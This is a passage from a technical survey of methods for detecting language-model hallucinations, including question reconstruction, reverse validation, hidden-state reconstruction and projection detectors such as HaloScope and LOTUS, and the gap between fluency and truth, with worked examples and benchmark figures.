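Both failures follow from what the method measures. If the same consistent set of probabilities governed both directions, Bayes' rule would give the chance of recovering the question:

$$P(Q \mid A) = P(Q)\,\frac{P(A \mid Q)}{P(A)}$$

$P(A \mid Q)$ is how likely the model is to give this answer to this question, and $P(A)$ is how likely it is to give that answer regardless of the question. For a given question, the score is therefore high if the answer, true or false, is relevant to the question and specific, meaning that the model would rarely give it to other questions.

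The next table uses invented probabilities and assumes 100 equally common questions in each case. The first three answers are to "What is the capital of Australia?" and the last is to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?"

| Answer | Correct? | Chance of this answer to this question | Sum of its chances over the other 99 | Chance of recovering the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | yes | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 |
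| Sydney | no | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Vienna | no | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Yes | yes | 0.90 | 49.5 | 0.02 |

Reconstruction is best at catching wrong answers that would be right for a different question. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, the method catches "Vienna" because that answer points to a question about Austria. It misses "Sydney" because Sydney isn't the capital of any other country. The method can also catch an answer that suits no question, such as a random list of actors. Such an answer is very improbable under every question, so the reconstructed questions are likely to differ widely.

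The score should track correctness when each question has its own distinctive answer, the answer doesn't repeat the question, and wrong answers tend to suggest a different question. Questions about capitals and film casts come close to meeting these conditions, unlike those answered with dates, counts, yes or no, or category labels. InterrogateLLM's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.75 on the maths problems in Deng and colleagues' tests, although maths might seem equally unsuitable. The method may work there because a worked solution repeats many of the problem's quantities, which a final number alone would not.

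Another widely used score is calculated in nearly the same way but isn't meant to detect falsehood. *Ragas*, a toolkit for evaluating systems that retrieve documents before answering, also has a model write questions from the answer, embeds them with ada-002 and averages their similarity to the original question. Es, James and colleagues (2023) call this average "answer relevance" and write that it "does not take into account factuality". A separate score checks the answer against the retrieved documents. *RESIN* (2026), which uses the relevance score to evaluate a retrieval system, also notes that an incorrect answer can be relevant.

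The similarity score is hard to interpret even as a measure of relevance. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) found that some of the generated questions were wrong or trivial paraphrases, and argued against treating cosine similarity as an absolute measure. A fixed threshold such as 0.91 has the same weakness, because when all the questions in a task share a template, a reconstruction with the wrong film title will still be quite similar to the original.

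### Reverse validation of whole passages

A passage about a person or organisation usually contains many details, which together should identify its subject. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (Yang, Sun and Wan, 2023) uses this to check the passage as a whole. One version of the method has a model turn the passage into a question whose answer is the subject's name, then answer that question without seeing the passage. The other version lists the subject's features, asks the model which entity has them, and has it state what percentage of them match. The passage passes if the model names the right subject and, in the second version, if more than 90% of the features match.

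They tested this on 300 short articles by ChatGPT, and human annotators found errors in 78 of them. The feature-list version caught 77% of the faulty articles, but only 48% of the articles it flagged were faulty. Its F1 was 0.59, compared with 0.52 for the question version and 0.41 for flagging everything. Many false alarms occurred because the program required names to match exactly. For an article about Maximilian II Emanuel, for example, the model returned "Max Emanuel, Elector of Bavaria", which the program counted as a failure.

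Reverse validation takes little compute because it rebuilds the subject only once. The question version used about 300 tokens and 2.7 seconds per article, compared with about 6,000 tokens and 29 seconds for a method in which one model cross-examines another.

### When the rebuilding model shares the mistake

One article that passed reverse validation wrongly said that the National Hockey League had 31 teams, although another had joined in 2021. Yang and colleagues attribute this to outdated training data, which contained the old number, so the description still matched what the model had learned about the league. The many correct details in such an article probably also help the model identify its subject.

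The same thing can happen with a single answer. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will answer "Sydney" and then rebuild a question about Australia. Yehuda and colleagues call this "hallucinating back and forth" and found that using several models reduced it, though this can't help when all the models share the misconception. Even so, the method seems to detect some of these misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Deng and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.73 for InterrogateLLM, close to its average on all seven benchmarks.

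Detection is less accurate when a different model rebuilds the question and that model knows less, because it may not recognise a correct answer. When Llama 2 7B rebuilt the questions from GPT-3's answers, the AUROC was 0.75 on films and 0.65 on books, compared with 0.82 and 0.71 when GPT-3 did it. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced ChatGPT with Llama 2 7B in the feature-list version. Llama 2 7B caught 90% of the faulty articles instead of 77%, but the share of flagged articles that were faulty fell from 48% to 35%.

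## Reconstructing a model's internal activations

Researchers can also reconstruct the hidden states that a model computes while it writes. A program compresses a hidden state into a short summary, rebuilds the state from that summary and measures how far the result differs from the original. A large difference means that the state is unlike those the program learned to rebuild, which the detector treats as a warning of possible hallucination. The method needs only one answer but requires access to the model's internals.

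There is little evidence that reconstruction error reveals false answers. Most related methods either use the part of the hidden state that survives compression or detect unusual input, such as misspelled text.

### Compressing and rebuilding a hidden state

The method comes from anomaly detection. *Trustworthy Intrusion Detection* (2024), which applies it to attacks on computer networks, computes the reconstruction error as

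$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

where $x$ is the original and $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt version. It flags anything with an error above a fixed threshold, on the assumption that a compressor fitted to normal data will represent abnormal data badly.

For a language model, $x$ is a hidden state, often taken from one layer at the last token of the answer. *Truncated singular value decomposition* (SVD) compresses it by finding the directions along which a collection of hidden states varies most and keeping only the coordinates along those directions. An *autoencoder* is a neural network that learns to copy its input through a narrow middle layer, and can also follow curved patterns. A *sparse autoencoder* has a very wide middle layer but is trained to use only a few of that layer's units, called features, for each hidden state.

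The meaning of a high reconstruction error depends on which hidden states the compressor was fitted to. A compressor fitted only to states from true answers might reconstruct those from false answers badly, but someone has to label the answers first. One fitted to states from everything the model writes will learn to reconstruct its common mistakes as well as its common facts. It may also flag a true answer on an obscure subject.

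### Projection and error in the linear case

With truncated SVD, the error has a simple geometric meaning. Let $h$ be a hidden state after subtracting the average state, and let the columns of $V_k$ be the $k$ directions that the compressor keeps. These directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so $V_k^\top V_k = I$. The rebuilt state is

$$\hat{h} = V_k V_k^\top h$$

and the leftover part is $r = h - \hat{h}$. Multiplying $r$ by $V_k^\top$ gives $V_k^\top h - V_k^\top h = 0$, which means that the leftover part is perpendicular to every direction the compressor kept. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

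$$\|h\|^2 = \|V_k^\top h\|^2 + \|h - \hat{h}\|^2$$

The squared length of the hidden state equals its squared projection onto the kept directions plus its squared reconstruction error.

Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but a two-dimensional example is enough to show how detection by reconstruction error can fail. Suppose the compressor keeps only the horizontal coordinate.

| Answer | Position | Squared length | Squared projection | Squared error |
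|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical but false | (4, 0.2) | 16.04 | 16 | 0.04 |
| Unusual but true | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 | 9 |

A detector that flags squared errors above 1 would flag the true answer and miss the false one. The false answer lies almost exactly on the axis along which answers normally vary, so the compressor reconstructs it well. A popular misconception could easily lie close to that axis too.

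SVD finds the directions along which hidden states vary most, and topic or wording may cause more of that variation than truth does. *HD-NDEs* (2025) plots hidden states along their two leading directions. True and false statements overlapped heavily on the True-False dataset but separated more clearly on TruthfulQA. The paper attributes the clearer separation to its selection of TruthfulQA statements with large differences in spelling, so the leading directions may have captured wording.

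### HaloScope: scoring answers by their projection

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, used SVD to train a detector on answers that nobody had labelled as true or false. They had a model answer many questions and took the hidden state at the last token of each question and answer. After subtracting the average, they scored each state by

$$\zeta = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j \, \langle h, v_j \rangle^2$$

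where $v_j$ is the $j$-th leading direction and $\sigma_j$ is its singular value, which is larger for directions with more variation. The score is a weighted squared projection, and a high value marks an answer as probably false. A threshold then splits the answers into suspected hallucinations and suspected truths, and a small neural network learns to tell the two groups apart. Only this network judges new answers.

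HaloScope resembles a reconstruction-error detector because both methods use the same directions. The total squared length of a given set of hidden states is fixed, so the directions that maximise the total squared projection also minimise the total squared error. Du and colleagues explain their choice of direction as finding the line that best fits the points.

For a single answer, though, the two scores tend to disagree. In the two-dimensional example, the false answer has the larger projection and the smaller error, so HaloScope's score would flag it but the error alarm would not. If all the centred hidden states had the same length, ranking them by unweighted projection would exactly reverse the ranking by error. Real lengths differ, so an answer can score high on both measures, as one at (4, 3) would. HaloScope's final score comes from the neural network, which receives the whole hidden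 state and can use directions that the projection ignored, so it is neither a projection nor a reconstruction error.

Du and colleagues expect false answers to have large projections because they assume that most answers are true and that the false ones lie further from the centre. A simplified case shows why the first assumption matters. Suppose all the true answers sit at 0 on a line and all the false ones at 10. After subtracting the average, each group's squared projection depends on the share of answers that are false.

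| Share of answers that are false | Average position | Squared projection, true | Squared projection, false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| 50% | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 8 | 64 | 4 |

The score works very well when 10% of the answers are false, contains no information at 50%, and ranks the answers in reverse at 80%, because it marks the smaller group as suspect. The reversal is less certain in real data, where false answers may be more scattered than true ones. Still, on questions that a model mostly gets wrong, a large projection is not reliable evidence of a false answer.

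Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on four question sets, and two of them, CoQA and TyDiQA-GP, include a passage to read. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models they tested, both now old.

| Model and method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, HaloScope | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
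| Llama 2 7B Chat, perplexity | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| OPT 6.7B, HaloScope | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| OPT 6.7B, semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| OPT 6.7B, perplexity | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

HaloScope scored higher in every comparison, though by only a few points on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA with Llama 2, it came close to a classifier trained on fully labelled answers, which scored 0.81. The projection score alone did worse than the full method on all four datasets with Llama 2, so the neural network accounts for part of the result.

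The method also needs some labels. Du and colleagues used 100 validation questions with known answers to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. These choices matter. Middle layers worked better than early or late ones, and adding up the scores from all layers lowered the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.79 to 0.66. They acknowledge that HaloScope performs worse when the unlabelled answers differ sharply from those it later judges.

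Later papers use the name "HaloScope" for somewhat different detectors. The version in OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, uses labelled answers to choose up to 15 directions and to decide whether a large or a small projection is suspect. It then trains a logistic regression. *SpanUQ* (2026) implements HaloScope as dimensionality reduction followed by logistic regression, trained on about 17,000 sequences. That version averaged 0.82, slightly above SelfCheckGPT's 0.80. Scores for these versions are weak evidence of how well the original method works, because it learned from its own guesses about which answers were false.

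*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du et al., 2025), which shares two authors with HaloScope, argues that a model's ordinary hidden states often fail to separate true and false answers clearly. It adds a vector to one of the model's middle layers to separate them better, and learns this vector from 32 labelled answers and additional unlabelled ones. The method reached an AUROC of 0.84 on TruthfulQA, close to the 0.855 of a fully supervised detector. This suggests that a few labels can improve detection more than a good guess about which directions matter.

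### Low-rank decomposition across layers

HaloScope compresses one hidden state per answer, but an answer has a hidden state for every token at every layer. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) presents LOTUS, a method that compresses this larger block of numbers. LOTUS first summarises each answer across its tokens, for example by taking the maximum value of each hidden-state dimension. Repeating this at nine middle layers gives a table $X$ with nine rows and thousands of columns.

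A *Tucker-2 decomposition* then compresses the rows and the columns separately:

$$G = U_L^\top X U_F$$

$U_L$ contains the leading directions across layers, and $U_F$ contains those across the hidden state's dimensions. For the summary of highest values, $G$ has 5 rows and 64 columns. Two more summaries describe the spread of the values and their changes between layers, bringing the total to 896 numbers per answer.

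Fitting the directions requires no labels. Sharma and colleagues describe the fit as retaining as much "energy" as possible, meaning the sum of squared values. As in the linear case, keeping the most energy also minimises the total reconstruction error. LOTUS then discards that error and trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the 896 numbers, using labels for true and false answers.

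LOTUS detects false output well. On four sets of questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.92 for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 3.1 8B, while HaloScope's ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 across both models. A detector can get a high AUROC partly by detecting hard questions, so Sharma and colleagues also compared true and false answers to the same question. LOTUS still scored between 0.81 and 0.88 on the two datasets for which they report this comparison.

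The two-sided compression contributes less to accuracy than these results might suggest. Ordinary principal component analysis, which compresses the whole table at once, came within 0.01 of LOTUS when it kept the same number of values and had all the training data. However, the Tucker-2 version stores far fewer coefficients (about 1.2 million instead of 46 million for Qwen) and did better in some tests with few labelled questions.

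*HARP* (2025) also combines a projection with labels, but takes its directions from the weights that turn hidden states into logits. It splits the hidden state into "semantic" and "reasoning" parts and trains a detector on the reasoning part. LOTUS beat it in all eight of Sharma and colleagues' comparisons, by 0.07 on average. Both results support the view that hidden states contain information about errors, but both methods use a classifier trained on labels to find it, and neither treats poor reconstruction of a hidden state as a sign of error.

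### Energy scores from sparse autoencoders

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, do use reconstruction error, as one half of a score for unusual input. A sparse autoencoder represents a hidden state $x$ by a list of feature activations $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds it as $Dz$, where $D$ is a matrix of learned directions. Their "energy score" is

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - Dz\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

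The first term is the squared reconstruction error divided by $s$, the median error on the autoencoder's training data. The second adds up the weights of the active features. Each weight depends on $p_i$, how often feature $i$ is active in that data, and is larger for rarer features. A feature active 10% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one active 1% of the time has a weight of 4.6.

This energy shares a name with the energy score computed from logits but is unrelated to it. It doesn't use the logits, so adding a constant to every logit would leave it unchanged. Detectors based on the two energies could easily disagree about the same text.

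Suresh and colleagues tested the score on a small model trained only on clean children's stories. When they put a typo in half of the words, the average energy rose from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped substantially with those of clean text. Most of the score probably comes from the rare features. The error term is measured relative to the median, so it should be around 1 for an ordinary hidden state. It can therefore contribute little to an average above 500 unless a few states have enormous errors.

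The score needs no truth labels, but the main experiments test it on strange inputs rather than false answers. These include typos, unusual writing styles, noisy speech transcripts and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Successful jailbreaks activated more features than unsuccessful ones. The researchers compute these signals while the model reads the prompt, before it replies, so the score can flag an unusual prompt but can't distinguish a correct reply to it from an incorrect one.

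Strange input makes errors more likely. Typos in 5% of the words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 67% to 51%. They lowered GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy from 91% to 86%, so for that model, a detector that flagged every question with typos would mostly flag correct answers.

### Distance from the average true answer

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, use sparse autoencoders to detect false answers and introduce yet another energy. Their "geometric potential energy" is

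$$E = \|z - \mu_{\text{true}}\|^2$$

where $z$ is the list of feature activations and $\mu_{\text{true}}$ is its average over answers labelled as true. This is a distance from a reference point, unrelated to the logit energy. It amounts to the crudest possible reconstruction, in which the program rebuilds every answer as the average true one. An unusual true answer could be as far from that average as a false one.

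Chen and colleagues mainly use this energy to decide which layers to examine. In Gemma 2 9B, the average energies of true and false answers were almost equal up to layer 22. Between layers 23 and 35, the gap grew from 5,862 to 121,245 before levelling off. They interpret this as a "phase transition" into error. But the activations themselves may also grow from layer to layer, which would widen a gap in squared distances even if the two groups were no easier to separate.

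The detector is a supervised probe. Within the chosen layers, the method selects the 100 features that most favour the wrong answer's token over the right one's, then trains a logistic regression on labelled answers. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.93 on HaluEval, the dataset it was trained on, and 0.80 on TriviaQA. HaloScope, which the paper lists as a supervised method, scored 0.84 on HaluEval and 0.79 on TriviaQA.

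Tests with parts of the method removed show how much the energy contributes.

| Layers | Features | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 | Random | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Chosen by energy | Random | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| All 42 | Chosen by effect on the answer | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Chosen by energy | Chosen by effect on the answer | 0.93 | 0.80 |

On TriviaQA, nearly all of the improvement came from the choice of features, and choosing the layers by energy added only 0.01 or 0.02. Energy was more useful on HaluEval, where the training and test answers came from the same dataset. The main comparisons don't include a detector that uses energy alone, and all the experiments used one model.

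### Hallucination as unfamiliar input

The two geometric detectors in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* do not fit a compressor, because statistics from a language model's full training data are rarely available. Liu and colleagues add that a small sample of that data could easily be biased. This is also a problem for any reconstruction-based detector meant to represent everything the model has learned.

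One of the two, fDBD, estimates the distance at which another token $c$ would overtake the top token $\hat{c}$ as

$$\frac{z_{\hat{c}} - z_c}{\|w_{\hat{c}} - w_c\|}$$

Here $z$ is a token's logit and $w$ its vector of weights in the output layer. If "Amundsen" has a logit of 3 and "Scott" a logit of 2, and their weight vectors are 0.5 apart, the distance is 2. The method divides this distance by the hidden state's distance from a central point, then averages the result over alternative tokens and then over the whole answer. A small final value means the model was close to choosing different tokens.

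In a model whose output layer has no bias term, such as Llama 3.2 3B, NCI (the detector based on alignment with the top token's weights) simplifies to the top logit divided by the length of the hidden state. NCI therefore depends on the overall level of the logits, which training constrains only weakly. The numerator of fDBD doesn't depend on that level, because it is a difference between two logits and a constant added to both cancels.

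Both scores seem to measure indecision more than unfamiliarity. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so fDBD compares how likely the top token and its alternatives are, then rescales the result. Liu and colleagues also found that information about familiar hidden states didn't help. NCI's AUROC on commonsense questions was 0.63 when they centred it on the average state from a set of training questions, and 0.66 when they derived the centre only from the model's weights.

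The table shows how well the detectors identified the model's wrong answers to commonsense questions and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and AQuA. The fDBD figures are for the version that averages over all alternative tokens and needs no labels.

| Model and task | Perplexity | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, commonsense | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
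| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, AQuA | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, commonsense | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GSM8K | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, AQuA | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The gains over perplexity are consistent but moderate. On TruthfulQA with the Llama model, NCI and fDBD both reached an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.64 for perplexity. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long. fDBD made generation only about 2% slower, and using labelled questions to choose how many alternative tokens to include raised its AUROC by at most 0.011.

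### The missing test of reconstruction error

Nobody appears to have published a test of the simplest version of the idea, which is to fit an autoencoder to a language model's hidden states and use the reconstruction error alone to detect the model's own false answers. The closest evidence is indirect and mixed.

Some evidence suggests that the hidden states of false answers might be harder to reconstruct. Sharma and colleagues compared the hidden states of true and false answers that Qwen 2.5 7B gave to questions accompanied by passages. The leading 64 directions captured about 65% of the variance among true answers but only 52% to 56% among false ones, so a compressor limited to 64 directions would lose a larger share of the variation among false answers. Part of the difference came from the questions. The *effective rank*, a measure of how many directions the variation spreads over, was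 about 2.1 times as high for false answers as for true ones overall, but about 1.6 times as high when each false answer was paired with a true answer to the same question.

*D-Score* (2026) makes a related proposal about the tokens within a single text, that their hidden states spread over more directions when a claim conflicts with what the model has learned. It counts how many directions are nearly as strong as the leading one, which requires neither labels nor repeated sampling. But a difference in spread between groups doesn't guarantee that reconstruction error separates individual answers. In Sharma and colleagues' data, true and false answers differed most in effective rank at the model's input, but a detector trained on that layer alone had an AUROC of 0.77. Detectors trained on the middle layers, where the differences in rank were smaller, averaged 0.87.

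Other results suggest that a model's internal activity looks normal for many false answers. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) measures this activity differently. Logical errors fell clearly outside the normal range for factual text, but errors of meaning often stayed inside it on the paper's main measures. A subtler measure detected hallucinations with 89% accuracy, though on only 80 examples and with thresholds tuned to each subject.

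*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It compresses the last hidden state with a neural network, estimates how probable the compressed state is, and treats improbable states as hallucinations. However, the method learns from pairs of factual and hallucinated examples, so labels help determine which states count as anomalies. It also measures probability instead of reconstruction error.

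*A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) computes a true residual score for image captions. It embeds several captions of the same road scene, finds a low-rank approximation of the whole set, and scores each caption by the distance between its embedding and the reconstructed version. The caption with the smallest residual counts as the most reliable. The method needs no labels, but it uses only the finished captions, not the model's hidden states. Like other methods based on agreement, it can fail when most of the captions share an error. If most of them mention a pedestrian who isn't there, the approximation will include the pedestrian, and a caption that correctly omits the pedestrian may get the largest residual.

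## Where the signals measure fluency instead of truth

Language models learn from text people have written, so their signals partly reflect how closely a sentence resembles that text. A sentence is *fluent* for a model if it reads naturally and resembles its training text. Fluent sentences are often true, so a detector that relies on fluency can do quite well, but it makes predictable mistakes on fluent falsehoods and awkwardly worded truths.

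### Four combinations of fluency and truth

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | Canberra is the capital of Australia. | Sydney is the capital of Australia. |
| Awkward | Of Australia the capital Canberra is. | Of Australia the capital Sydney is. |

The probability that a model gives to a sentence mostly separates fluent sentences from awkward ones. A detector based on it will tend to accept the fluent but false sentence about Sydney and flag the awkward but true one about Canberra. It judges fluent true sentences and awkward false ones correctly, so it looks like a truth detector when most examples are of those two kinds. Suppose 80% of the true sentences in a test are fluent and 80% of the false ones are awkward. A detector that measures only fluency would have an AUROC of 0.80. If half of each group were fluent, its AUROC would be 0.50.

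The next table shows the mistakes to expect on these four sentences, given how each signal works.

| Signal | Likely to miss | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood or perplexity | Fluent and false | Awkward and true |
| Energy or spilled energy | Fluent and false, if the score follows familiarity | Awkward and true, if the score follows familiarity |
| Error in rebuilding a hidden state | Fluent and false | Awkward and true |
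| Error in rebuilding the question | Both false sentences | Neither true sentence |

The condition on energy matters because the direction of the plain energy score varied between models in Chatterjee and colleagues' tests. Spilled energy includes surprisal, so it should share at least some of likelihood's mistakes. Rebuilding the question fails differently, because all four sentences repeat its key words. Methods that compare repeated answers also miss "Sydney" if the model gives that answer every time.

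### A model's own mistakes

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured how well the average log-probability per token separates correct answers to trivia questions from wrong ones. The study takes its measure of *sensitivity* from psychology, where it describes how well a person can tell a faint signal from noise:

$$d_a = \frac{\mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{correct}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{wrong}}^2)/2}}$$

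Here $\mu$ is each group's average score and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. A sensitivity of 0 means the two averages are equal, and at 3 the groups barely overlap.

Cacioli had three small open models (Llama 3 8B, its instruction-tuned version and Mistral 7B Instruct) each score the correct answer from the dataset and a wrong answer that the model itself had written. Sensitivity was close to 0, and in most conditions the correct answer had a lower average probability than the wrong one. With randomly chosen wrong answers instead, sensitivity rose to between 1.7 and 3.4.

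Cacioli concludes that the models do have a truth signal, but that the fluency of their own errors hides it. The random answers are weak support for this, because a random answer may not suit the question. If a question asks for a river, "Beethoven" is improbable for reasons that have little to do with knowing the right river. In a more persuasive test from the same study, the models chose between the correct answer and three wrong ones of similar subject and length, and were right 80% to 97.5% of the time. However, the high scores suggest that the wrong options were fairly easy to rule out.

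The near-zero result also has more than one possible cause. The model wrote the wrong answers, so it was already inclined towards them and their wording, while someone else wrote the correct ones. The answers being compared therefore differ in wording as well as truth. The automatic marking also counted many correct answers as wrong, which would push sensitivity towards 0. When the models had written both the correct and the wrong answers, average log-probability reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84 on the trivia questions at a temperature of 1. Likelihood therefore seems more useful for comparing answers by the same model than for comparing a model's text with a person's.

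### Unlikely events and impossible ones

A model can also give a higher probability to an impossible sentence than to a merely unusual one. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested this with pairs of sentences that differ in one word. One set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends with one of five words:

- "Doctor" describes a typical event.
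- "Patient" describes an unusual event, but the word is related to the topic.
- "Guest" describes an unusual event, and the word is unrelated to the topic.
- "Medication" is related to the topic but makes the sentence impossible, because a medication can't discover anything.
- "Stamp" is unrelated and also makes the sentence impossible.

The researchers counted how often a model gave the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on the English sentences, with 154 pairs per comparison. The words are examples of each type.

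| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Possible sentence more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Stamp | 100% |
| Doctor | Medication | 98% |
| Patient | Stamp | 96% |
| Guest | Stamp | 79% |
| Patient | Medication | 76% |
| Guest | Medication | 31% |

The model did very well when the possible event was also typical. In the last row, it gave the impossible sentence a higher probability in more than two thirds of the pairs, probably because "medication" often appears near "cure" and "disease", while "guest" does not. No model that Michaelov and colleagues tested did better than chance on this comparison, in English or in Mandarin. Increasing model size didn't help. In the Pythia family, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, more training improved the results on the other comparisons but not on this one.

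A perplexity detector applied to these pairs would usually rate the impossible sentence as less suspect. The study measured only probabilities, so it doesn't show that the models would call that sentence true if asked. It used base models without instruction tuning and covered just one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless object does something only a living thing can do. Word frequency also affected the results, as the models tended to favour sentences with more common words.

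### What scores from hidden states respond to

Scores computed from a model's internals can also respond more to other faults than to wrong facts. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, wrote simple answers such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438" and then damaged them in five ways. The questions were about multiplication, historical dates and counting words. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct read the answers in a teacher-forced test, and the researchers computed three scores:

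- The *hidden score* measures the volume that the tokens' hidden states span.
- *Matrix entropy* measures how evenly those states spread over different directions.
- The *attention score* measures how strongly each token attends to itself.

The table gives the AUROC for the most severe version of each fault, with the three subjects mixed together.

| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
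|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hedging word, such as "maybe" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Several conflicting answers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Of the five faults, wrong numbers gave the result closest to 0.5 for every score. Irrelevant answers were easy to detect, and conflicting answers produced near-perfect results in opposite directions. A user who saw only a high average across all five could easily conclude that the scores detect falsehood.

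The scores are weak on wrong numbers partly because the subjects were mixed. On multiplication alone, the three scores reached 0.86 to 0.92, but their typical values differed so much between subjects that a single threshold worked badly across them. On dates and counting, they ranged from 0.53 to 0.75 even within one subject. These figures also slightly overstate performance, because Yeats and colleagues report the best layer for each result.

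### Human labels for fluency and fact

Testing whether a detector measures fluency instead of truth requires separate labels for each. *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (Sinha, Gamba et al., 2025) provides these labels for more than 7,000 answers by 16 open models to questions about award-winning papers on language technology. There are 100 questions in each of nine languages. Native speakers with a background in the field wrote the questions and judged the facts and the language of the answers.

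The data contain all four combinations of fluency and truth, but the mix depends on the language. In English, French, Spanish, Hindi and Bengali, the main problem was wrong facts, while in Gujarati and Telugu it was awkward language. Most Italian answers were both fluent and correct, and Malayalam answers were spread fairly evenly over the four combinations. Assuming that models always write fluently would therefore be wrong for some of these languages.

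Sinha and colleagues define a hallucination as an answer that is fluent but false, so an awkward false answer doesn't count. They tested six existing detectors and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinations and for all other answers. The detectors scored between 0.29 and 0.46 on all the answers and between 0.41 and 0.53 on the fluent ones alone. In Telugu, leaving out the awkward answers raised every detector's score, by 0.10 to 0.32. In English, no score changed by more than 0.04, and two of the six fell.

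Awkward language explains some of the failures, especially in Telugu, where a detector lost points under this definition for flagging an awkward false answer. But the detectors also did badly on fluent text, so telling true answers from false ones was hard even without awkward wording. Most of the six detectors compare the answer with the paper, one compares repeated answers, and none uses energy or reconstruction. The dataset includes a logit for each token, so other researchers could test a raw-logit score on all four combinations. They couldn't compute the energy score, which requires the logits of the whole vocabulary.

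### Why likely text can be false

Next-token prediction, the first stage of training, rewards likely text whether or not it is true. Suppose that in a certain context, a fraction $f_k$ of the training texts continue with token $k$, and the model gives that token a probability of $p_k$. The average loss is

$$-\sum_k f_k \log p_k$$

which is lowest when each $p_k$ equals $f_k$. If 60% of the texts that finish a sentence repeat a misconception and 40% give the correct answer, training pushes the model towards a probability of 0.6 for the misconception.

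If a fact appears in only one table in the training data, the model has little opportunity to learn it and may give the true statement less probability than a false one containing a name or number that is common in similar sentences. Rarity doesn't explain every error. In the CAP data, the papers behind hallucinated answers had about as many citations as the papers behind the others. But all of these papers had won awards, so the comparison doesn't cover truly obscure work.

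A model can also lower its loss by learning to distinguish kinds of text, since the same sentence may end differently in an encyclopedia than on a joke website. It may therefore give "Canberra" a much higher probability in a geography textbook than in casual conversation. Some of the corrections below use this dependence on context.

Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give useful answers. This *post-training* can change the model's probabilities even where its knowledge stays the same. On Cacioli's trivia questions, at a temperature of 1, average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.84 for base Llama 3 and 0.77 for the instruction-tuned version. Sensitivity was almost the same for both, at 1.45 and 1.39, and Cacioli suggests that instruction tuning mainly changed how readily the model commits to an answer. The effect also depends on the signal, since spilled energy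 gave better results after instruction tuning in Minut and colleagues' experiments.

### False statements that training reinforces

Post-training can also make particular false statements more familiar to a model. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied how this happens in reinforcement learning for models that reason step by step:

1. The model writes several chains of reasoning for the same question, each with a final answer.
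2. A grader checks only the final answers.
3. Training raises the probability of the whole text that led to a correct answer, including any false statements in the reasoning.

In one example, the final answer "Mount Everest" is correct, but the reasoning places the mountain in Arizona before retracting the claim. The reward also applies to the false claim. In the experiments, between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a factual error.

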